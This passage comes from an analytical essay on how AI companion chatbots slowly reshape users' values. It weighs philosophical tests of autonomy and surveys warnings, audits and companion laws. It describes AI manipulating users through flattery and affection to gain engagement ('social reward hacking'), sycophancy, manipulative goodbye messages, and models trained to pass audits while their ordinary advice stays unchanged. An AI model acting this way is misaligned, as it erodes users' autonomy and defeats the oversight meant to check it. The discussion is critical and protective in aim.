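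Dworkin added that people's reflection must be free of influences such as hypnosis and subliminal messages. But Colburn notes that Dworkin admitted he had no general way to tell influences that subvert reflection from those that improve it.

Christman answers by looking at how the desire developed. Mele (1993) quotes his conditions in *History and Personal Autonomy*. The first is that the person did not resist the desire's development while paying attention to it, or would not have resisted if they had paid attention. The second is that their lack of resistance is not due to something that inhibits self-reflection. The third is that the reflection is at least minimally rational and free of self-deception.

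The widower didn't notice what was happening, so the test is what he would have done if someone had shown him every occasion on which the companion asked about the journey. The new priority is his own if he would have said that it was right to ask, because the drive did exhaust him. It isn't his own if he would have told the companion to stop, even if he is content with the priority now.

This is hard to check because nobody can question the man he was two years ago. But the app may have saved the conversations, while soap opera viewers had no comparable record of what influenced them. Researchers could show the conversations to new users who still had his old priorities and ask whether they would accept the same treatment. Researchers don't seem to have asked this in any of the chatbot experiments described so far. In the study of biased writing assistants, telling people about the bias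 afterwards did not undo its effect, but that doesn't establish whether they accepted the influence.

**Adaptation.** Elster worries about people who unconsciously shrink their wants to fit what they can get. If the widower's daughter emigrated, he might start saying that family visits had always been overrated. A user who can't find a partner might decide that human relationships aren't worth the trouble, and an agreeable companion probably wouldn't challenge that conclusion.

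Elster does not object to character planning, in which people knowingly reshape their wants to suit their circumstances. The widower might deliberately take up gardening because he can no longer travel. Colburn argues that Elster never properly explains how this differs from the kinds of adjustment he does object to. The difference can't simply be that the other process is unconscious, because most preferences form unconsciously, including the desire for food.

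Colburn instead proposes that an influence reduces people's independence when it is covert, meaning that it could explain their commitment only if it were hidden from them. In an example borrowed from Roger Crisp, a cinema flashes single-frame advertisements for ice cream during a film. The audience think they want ice cream because it is delicious, and they could not sincerely give the hidden frames as their only reason. Likewise, the fox can't go on believing that the grapes are sour if he knows he believes it only because they are out of reach.

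By this standard, a companion that warned the widower about driving at night would not be influencing him covertly, since he could know exactly how it had persuaded him and still agree. Repeated sympathy about his tiredness is a harder case. If he realised he had stayed home mainly because of the repetition, he would need to find another reason or change his mind. A model's lean can be hidden without being covert in Colburn's sense, because many users might still agree with its advice after learning about the lean.

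### Where the tests give different answers

Each of these versions of the widower's story fails a different test.

| What happened | Does he endorse the change on reflection? | Would he have accepted how it happened, or did he? | Did he avoid unconsciously shrinking his wants? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The companion steered him away from visits. He likes his new priorities but would have objected if he had noticed | Yes | No | Yes |
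| His daughter emigrated, and he came to think visits were overrated without realising why. He would have welcomed the change if he had noticed | Yes | Yes | No |
| He could no longer drive, so he asked the companion to help him care less about visits. It worked, and he now wishes he still cared | No | Yes | Yes |

The first version most resembles gradual influence by a companion, and only the history test detects a problem with it. The endorsement test relies on the judgement of someone the companion has already influenced. Checking whether his values are coherent wouldn't help because, as Christman points out, thorough conditioning can produce perfectly coherent desires.

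The history test also has a gap. It was designed to exclude influences that stop people from reflecting, and a mild question about a long drive does not obviously do that. Someone who hears the question a hundred times may reflect each time and still end up with values they would not have chosen. The test works best if the person considers the whole pattern, because each question would seem harmless on its own.

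Sharma and colleagues found evidence that some users sent messages Claude had drafted and later regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". They call a value judgement inauthentic if it doesn't reflect the person's own values, though they don't treat all deference to an AI as harmful. Regret about a message is easier to detect than regret about a change in values, because the person still has the values that the message went against. If the widower's values have changed, he may no longer have the ones that would make him regret the change.

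### Ready-made values

People can also lose something when they fully agree to be influenced, as Nguyen argues in *Value Capture* (2024). Nguyen describes a couple who spoiled a European holiday with friends by refusing to go to the opera because it wouldn't add enough steps to their Fitbits. People buy fitness trackers willingly, often for the motivation, but Nguyen objects to what the trackers motivate them to do.

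Value capture happens when someone adopts a value from outside, usually a simplified one, and lets it dominate their decisions without adapting it to their own life. In an interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026), Nguyen says that technologies, like institutions, can present people with these simplified values.

Getting a value from someone else is not objectionable in itself. A friend taught Nguyen to love jazz, but would have been disappointed if, ten years later, he had loved it in exactly the way she did. People normally try out a value, notice whether it makes their life interesting or miserable, and adjust it. Nguyen was miserable as a rock climber when he pursued harder and harder climbs, and much happier after he switched to elegant ones. Someone who adopts a ready-made value skips this process. They have consented only by accepting the whole package, as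 people do with a software licence.

A companion can be more like the jazz friend than the Fitbit, because users can question its advice and it can adapt that advice to their lives. But it can also supply simple formulas. Suppose the widower's companion often tells him to protect his energy, and he begins to judge every invitation by how tired it will make him. He might still say that family matters most to him. Nguyen calls this application capture. The person describes the value as before but applies it by a narrower standard, so a questionnaire about broad values could miss the change entirely.

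Companions might also weaken the feedback that people use to adjust their values. If the widower found his quiet Sundays dull, he might start visiting his daughter again. A companion that keeps him entertained gives him less reason to go, even if its advice is neutral.

Nguyen is undecided about whether value capture violates autonomy. In an earlier version of the argument, Nguyen claimed that it did, but dropped the claim after reading feminist critics of idealised pictures of the independent self. Nguyen still objects that ready-made values tend to fit people badly. The fit is a matter of degree, and some people may sensibly accept a worse one in return for clarity and motivation.

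### Being able to change course

Ammann (2023) argues in *1. Premise one* that people's values are malleable. Later in the same series of posts, which is about how AI might change those values, Ammann calls a value change legitimate if it came about in an acceptable way, whatever the person ends up valuing. An important factor is how far people direct the change themselves and whether they can slow, stop or redirect it.

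Ammann also compares three ways of coming to love jazz. Daniel suspects he is missing something, so he goes to concerts and listens carefully until he loves the music. Elsa learns to love it in a cult that uses drugs and psychological pressure. Finley is indifferent at first, but a recommendation algorithm keeps suggesting jazz videos, and within weeks Finley is obsessed. Ammann thinks Daniel's change is legitimate and Elsa's isn't. Ammann places Finley's somewhere in between, because Finley never sought the change and the algorithm may have made it harder to stop.

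The widower is most like Finley. He could have changed course at any time by ignoring the companion's question, but only if he had noticed that he was changing. A person who asks a companion to help them become more patient, and regularly checks their progress, is much more like Daniel.

One reader of the series objected that some good changes don't let people turn back halfway, just as stopping in the middle of a hanging bridge may be dangerous. Ammann accepted that the standard would rule out some changes people might later be glad of, even pressing a button that made everyone peaceful, but thought abandoning it risked much worse.

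Ammann's view also counts against companions that keep people's values as they are. An AI assistant that recommends only hobbies and communities that suit a person's existing values may stop them from discovering new values. A companion that perfectly mirrored its user would never impose a value on them, but it could still hinder a change they would have directed themselves.

*The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) recommends something close to having companions ask questions and leave the answers to the user. It contrasts Socratic inquiry with persuasion, which tends to undermine people's ownership of their views. The distinction is sensible, but questions can steer people too. The widower's companion never told him to stay at home, and in the experiment on real dilemmas from Reddit, people's priorities shifted for a few minutes after they talked with chatbots instructed not to recommend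 anything.

### Who gains from the change?

In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) approach the problem from the developer's side. Aligning an AI system means making it reliably do what it should, which often includes serving its user's goals. Developers usually assume that those goals stay fixed while the system learns about them, but in a long relationship the AI changes those goals and also influences how the user rates it.

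Kirk and colleagues describe a risk they call social reward hacking. The AI uses social cues, such as flattery or displays of affection, to shape users' preferences in ways that earn it longer conversations or better ratings at the expense of users' long-term well-being. This can happen even if neither the company nor the user intends it, which they think may be the most worrying case, because people at least know to guard against swindlers. They also think a well-designed AI could help people become more like who they want to be, but they acknowledge that legitimate influence is hard to distinguish from undue influence in practice.

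Effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, have discussed online whether companies have a reason to influence users. One person worried that technology companies or governments might craft the opinions of people's AI friends. Another doubted that companies would use AI partners for product placement or political manipulation. This person expected users to pay by subscription, so a company would depend on their trust and have little to gain by betraying it.

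This is a reasonable point about advertising. A company whose only income is subscriptions has no advertisers to please, and a scandal could cost it many customers. But a subscription business also wants people to stay in their AI relationships, and keep paying, for as long as possible, according to a separate post on the same subject. At £15 a month, a user who leaves after six months pays £90, while one who stays for five years pays £900. The business would therefore profit if its users came to care less about human companionship, even if it never promoted a product or a politician.

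Trust protects users only from influences they can discover. The widower would probably cancel if he learned that the company had trained his companion to keep him at home. But he is unlikely to find out, and the company may not have intended it, since the companion could have picked up the habit from training on users' approval. The argument also assumes that people pay, but many use free chatbots as companions, and subscriptions remove only one of the motives for manipulation.

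A company's profit motive doesn't by itself make a change objectionable, because novelists also profit from moving their readers. But it does make users less likely to accept how the change happened if they find out. The widower might forgive a friend who worried too much about his driving, but not a company that earned more when he stayed home.

### Does it matter which way people change?

The same companion can be good for one person and bad for another. Leuenberger argues in *How AI Companions Influence Who You Take Yourself to Be* that agreeable, non-judgemental companions can help people reflect on themselves and become more confident. They can also leave people's self-deceptions uncorrected, partly because a companion has only the information its user chooses to share.

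Suppose a woman whose husband constantly belittles her uses the same companion as the widower. It takes her side, asks what she needs and tells her she is allowed to put herself first. After two years she values her independence more and no longer apologises for everything. Most people would welcome this change and regret the widower's, although the companion influenced both in the same way and neither noticed.

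If only the process matters, the two changes must be judged the same way. That is hard to accept, and people don't judge other influences like that. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that many institutions shape preferences on purpose. Schools try to make children fair and tolerant, and health campaigns try to make people want to smoke less. Feminist scholars have long argued that unequal power shapes what women want from work and family, so those wants can't be taken at face value. On that view, the companion may have helped undo an earlier influence the woman had never agreed to.

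However, judging changes by their direction raises the problem of who decides which directions are good. One of the effective altruists wanted to stop companies from offering AI romantic partners to most people under 30, largely because fewer of them would form families. A critic replied that people had used birth rates to justify many regressive ideas, such as opposition to accepting gay people. The effective altruist answered that if we refuse to shape our values deliberately, the market will shape them, whether or not we would endorse the result. Both had a point. Television's effect on births in Brazil could likewise look like liberation to one observer and decline to another.

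Whether a change is good is a separate question from whether someone wronged the person who changed. The direction of the change matters to the first question, and the process matters to the second. A man might be glad that his sister tricked him into seeing a doctor and still object to the trick. The woman might feel the same if she learned that her companion encouraged every user to put themselves first, whatever their circumstances. Or she might say that she would gladly have accepted its help if she had known. In that case she has no complaint, but the widower still does.

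The widower's consent would not answer other people's complaints. His daughter never agreed to the change, and she has lost most of her Sundays with him. She can't demand that he visit, and he might have stopped for many other reasons. But if companions made a large share of a population less attentive to their families, the relatives would have to live with the result, much as students who disliked TikTok had to live on a campus where everyone else used it. The consent argument does not cover those relatives, even if every user's consent is valid.

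## What would protect people better than choice alone?

The most promising protections against a slow change in values show people which views a companion favours and make it easier to stop using it. A short warning can make an AI's arguments less persuasive during a conversation, but it probably does much less against a slant in everyday advice. Most existing laws deal with suicide, children and people who mistake a chatbot for a human, and they hardly address slow influence on adults.

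Acute harm is easier to legislate against because it usually occurs at a recognisable moment. When someone writes that they want to die, software can detect the message and offer a helpline number. The widower's companion influenced him without any such message for software to detect.

### Warnings

In September 2026, Reed Orchinik and David Rand published two experiments with Americans in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. Some participants first read a short warning that language models can be told to persuade people and may emphasise one side of an issue. A model then tried to change every participant's mind. In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of fifteen political questions with Grok 4.5. One of the fifteen, whether the country would have fewer problems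 with more emphasis on traditional family ties, is close to a question about values.

People who saw a warning changed their answers about half as much as those who didn't (48% less, 95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). The effect was clear for housing but borderline for the other questions. Some people in the second experiment were also told which side the model would take, but this made no significant difference. The warnings did not significantly reduce trust in AI generally, so they seem to do users little harm. However, the experiments did not test whether people who see a warning also dismiss good advice.

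Orchinik and Rand measured opinions immediately after one conversation. Some participants may also have guessed the purpose of the warning and reported less change than they felt. Still, the effect is large for a warning of a few sentences.

Telling users of the biased writing assistants about the bias, however, did not reduce its effect, possibly because people who are on guard can discount a chatbot's open arguments, but an autocomplete suggestion contains no argument to discount. A companion that argues for a policy is like the chatbot, but one that repeatedly sympathises with the widower's tiredness is more like the autocomplete.

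The experiments' warning that the AI might be trying to persuade people was also accurate, because the AI was trying to. It would be hard to write an equally accurate warning for companions, since most have no instructions to change anyone's values. A user who sees the same notice every evening will probably stop reading it, too.

### Less warmth and easier goodbyes

The four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues provides indirect evidence about limiting companions' relationship-seeking behaviour. People were less sad to part with a more distant AI and ended the month equally healthy, so a limit would probably make companions easier to leave without harming their users. The trial's unpublished results on policy debates may help show whether a limit would also make companions less persuasive.

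But people enjoyed the distant AI less and felt less understood by it, and feeling understood may be the main reason a lonely person uses a companion. A moderate limit would reduce these benefits less, because the AI's appeal peaked at about half the strongest setting in the trial. A cap at that level would affect only unusually effusive companions.

Reducing sycophancy could move users further towards the AI's own lean, because a companion that agrees less has to say something else, and what it says may reflect that lean. In the simple model of mirroring and lean, which uses invented numbers, cutting the mirroring from 80% to 50% would more than double the user's movement towards the lean in a year, from about 10% of the gap to 23%. Offering arguments from several sides would avoid this better than simply disagreeing more.

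Alex Cardinell, who runs the companion company Nomi.AI, told Axios that sycophancy is the hardest problem for companion developers. But some users like a companion that disagrees with them. Sara Megan Kay said her AI husband sometimes tells her no, and that they enjoy talking through their differences. Companies don't yet know how many of their customers feel the same way.

Developers could also make it easier to end the relationship. The simplest step would be to remove the manipulative goodbye messages that some companion apps use, which few users would miss.

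Knox and colleagues suggest a more ambitious approach, based on the Tamagotchi, a digital pet popular in the 1990s. Children were upset when neglected Tamagotchis died, but some instead grew up, found a partner and left. A companion could leave on similarly happy terms. The idea is untested, and Knox and colleagues warn that attached users might object strongly to a companion designed to die. Even a happy departure would deprive the widower of company he may need.

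### Audits, settings and moving to a rival

Researchers and newspapers already measure how models lean, but they mostly test models that have no history with a user. In a useful audit of companions, auditors would create accounts for invented users of different ages and beliefs, chat from each one for several weeks, and then ask each companion for advice on the same dilemmas. They would record what the companion recommended and which options it left out. They would need to repeat the test after major updates, because successive versions of a model can lean differently.

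Italian viewers' limited response to RAI's new slant suggests that publishing audit results would help mainly those who care enough to look. It might also encourage people to sort themselves, with religious users choosing religious companions and secular users choosing secular ones. Fewer people would then get a companion with a lean they didn't want, but the two groups might move further apart. Developers could also train a model to do well on the audit without changing the advice it ordinarily gives.

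California will soon have a similar system for child safety. Under SB 1119, a 2026 law, companies that let children use their companion chatbots must have the chatbots independently audited by 2029 and every two years afterwards, and must publish a summary (CalMatters, 2026). Lawmakers could extend the audits to cover companions' lean, although paying for them might raise prices.

Letting users choose a companion's outlook would help only people who use the setting. Most companion users keep the defaults, so the default outlook would affect a population's values more than the choice of alternatives would.

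The setting also has to work. A model may not have the outlook its developer advertises, as Gab's Arya shows. Developers might be able to steer a model's values by adjusting its internal numbers, as Kirk and colleagues did with warmth, but a broad value may be harder to isolate.

Even a reliable setting could give people what they want now at the expense of what they want for themselves. Knox and colleagues compare this to giving a cigarette to someone who craves one but also wants to stop smoking. The widower might choose a sympathetic companion because he wants sympathy tonight. A better setting would also let him record that he wants to stay close to his daughter, and show him every few months how often the companion had encouraged him to stay at home, a pattern he couldn't see in any single conversation. This would take some effort, and he might not enjoy reading the results.

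Letting users move their saved history to a rival companion would make leaving easier for some who can't bear to lose their conversations. But the companion users studied by Hwang and colleagues took to an unfamiliar chatbot within weeks, so lost history may be a smaller obstacle than it seems.

Moving a history would also give another company a record of the user's private life, and it could carry over the first companion's influence. If the first companion had noted that the widower prefers quiet Sundays, the second would start with that assumption. Users would need to be able to read and edit the notes before moving them.

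### California and New York

California's SB 243 came into force on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Law on Companion Chatbots (SB 243) enters into force with grace period*. It covers chatbots that can meet people's social needs and sustain a relationship, and protects users of all ages. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), the text of the law, requires companies to disclose that a chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person could be misled. Companies must also have a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and for referring users at risk to crisis services. Injured users can sue, but the law doesn't address gradual influence on adults.

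SB 1119 replaces SB 243's special duties towards minors with stricter ones, most of which start on 1 July 2027. For users under 18, companions will by default carry no memories from one conversation to the next and limit use to one hour at a time and two hours a day. They must not claim to be conscious, encourage a child to rely on them for emotional support or use excessive flattery. OpenAI supported the law, as Lecher reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026).

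An earlier draft of the bill came closer to addressing slow influence. It targeted validation likely to impair a user's "autonomy, decisionmaking, or choice", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). The final text restricts only praise or flattery that is out of proportion to the context, so a companion could agree with everything a teenager said as long as it avoided excessive praise or flattery. The law reaches adults only indirectly, because a company that does not determine users' ages must give everyone the protections meant for children.

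New York has had a law for users of AI companions of all ages since November 2025. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700* defines a companion as a system that remembers past interactions, asks unprompted questions about emotions and sustains a dialogue about personal matters. It excludes systems designed and marketed mainly for research, technical help or efficiency, so it may not cover a general chatbot that someone uses as a friend.

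New York State's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* requires companies to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users. New York State Senate's *Section 1702 Notifications* (2025) requires them to tell users they are not talking to a human at the start of an interaction (though no more than once a day) and every three hours if it continues. Few people are likely to see the second notice, since most companion sessions are much shorter than that. The notices also don't address values, and the widower's companion has influenced him even though he knows it is software.

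Governor Kathy Hochul signed a much stricter law on 28 October 2026, as Levy reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) bans companions from presenting personal opinions, flattering users or implying a relationship with them. It also bans them from using health or other personal information that a user shared more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. The state can seek up to $25,000 for each violation.

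The memory rule would do more than any other rule in these laws to prevent slow, personalised influence, because the companion couldn't build a profile of the user. But the law allows these features for adults once a company has checked their age. The ban on opinions covers only replies framed as the companion's own opinion, so a companion could still leave an option out of its advice.

The drawbacks could be considerable. In *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, the Business Council objected that an earlier version would effectively keep minors from using educational and general-purpose tools. The council represents businesses that would have to comply, but the concern is reasonable. Under the final text, a general chatbot that helps with homework may have to forget by the next day that a pupil is dyslexic. Extending the same rule to adults would remove much of what they value in a companion.

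### The European Union and China

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since February 2025. It applies to all AI systems and protects adults as well as children. The ban covers a system if it meets three conditions: it uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques; these materially distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision; and the resulting decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The distortion can be the aim of the system or just its effect.

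Gradual influence on adults could fall within this ban, but most of it probably doesn't. A company that trained a companion to make users feel guilty about seeing friends would be a plausible target. A bias that came from training data would be much harder to challenge, because it isn't obviously a manipulative technique and may never lead to one identifiable harmful decision. The Act separately bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, and its preamble mentions harms that accumulate over time in connection with this ban. That might help an isolated elderly user, though loneliness is not one of the listed vulnerabilities.

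Duball reports in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* that, since 2 August 2026, the Act has also required companies to tell people when they are interacting with AI. Like New York's notices, this requirement addresses deception about what a companion is, but not about which values it favours.

China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. They apply to services that offer the public ongoing emotional interaction, and they cover adults, with extra protection for minors and elderly people. The law firm Latham & Watkins reports that providers must take steps to prevent addiction. They must also submit safety assessments before launch and when they reach 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly users. Carnegie Endowment (2026) said the draft rules went significantly beyond China's earlier focus on controlling content because they targeted psychological harm.

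These rules come closer than the American ones to addressing slow effects on adults, since dependence often develops over months. But Article 8 bans content that violates "socialist core values", and the draft required training data to conform to them, according to Mayer Brown's *China Issues Draft Rules on Interactive AI Services* (2026). A companion that gradually drew its users towards those values would comply with the rules.

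### Who decides what a companion may say?

China's rules illustrate a serious objection to regulating content. A government that can forbid companions to undermine certain values can influence what millions of people hear in private, the kind of power regulation is supposed to limit. The shift in RAI's news after Italy's change of government showed that democracies face this risk too. A ban on "anti-family" advice might protect the widower's daughter, but it could also stop the companion from helping the woman whose husband belittled her.

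In the United States, such a ban would also face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. An executive order in December 2025 created a federal task force to challenge state AI laws on this and other grounds, according to the law firm Nelson Mullins. States may have more room to regulate if courts treat a companion as a product rather than as protected speech. Axios reports that courts did so in lawsuits against Character.AI.

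The objection is much weaker against rules that don't favour particular values. A government can ban companions from manipulating users who try to say goodbye, or require companies to let users export their histories, without deciding how much anyone should care about family. Audits are harder to keep neutral, because someone has to choose the test dilemmas and decide what counts as leaning towards a value. Letting several independent groups test companions and publish their methods would be safer than relying on one official score, because companies might adjust their models just to raise that score.

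Unregulated companions would not be neutral either, because the companies that own them can still change what they say, as xAI did with Grok. A law could require these companies to publish the standing instructions they give their companions. This would expose some of the pressure from governments and companies, but not a bias that came from training.
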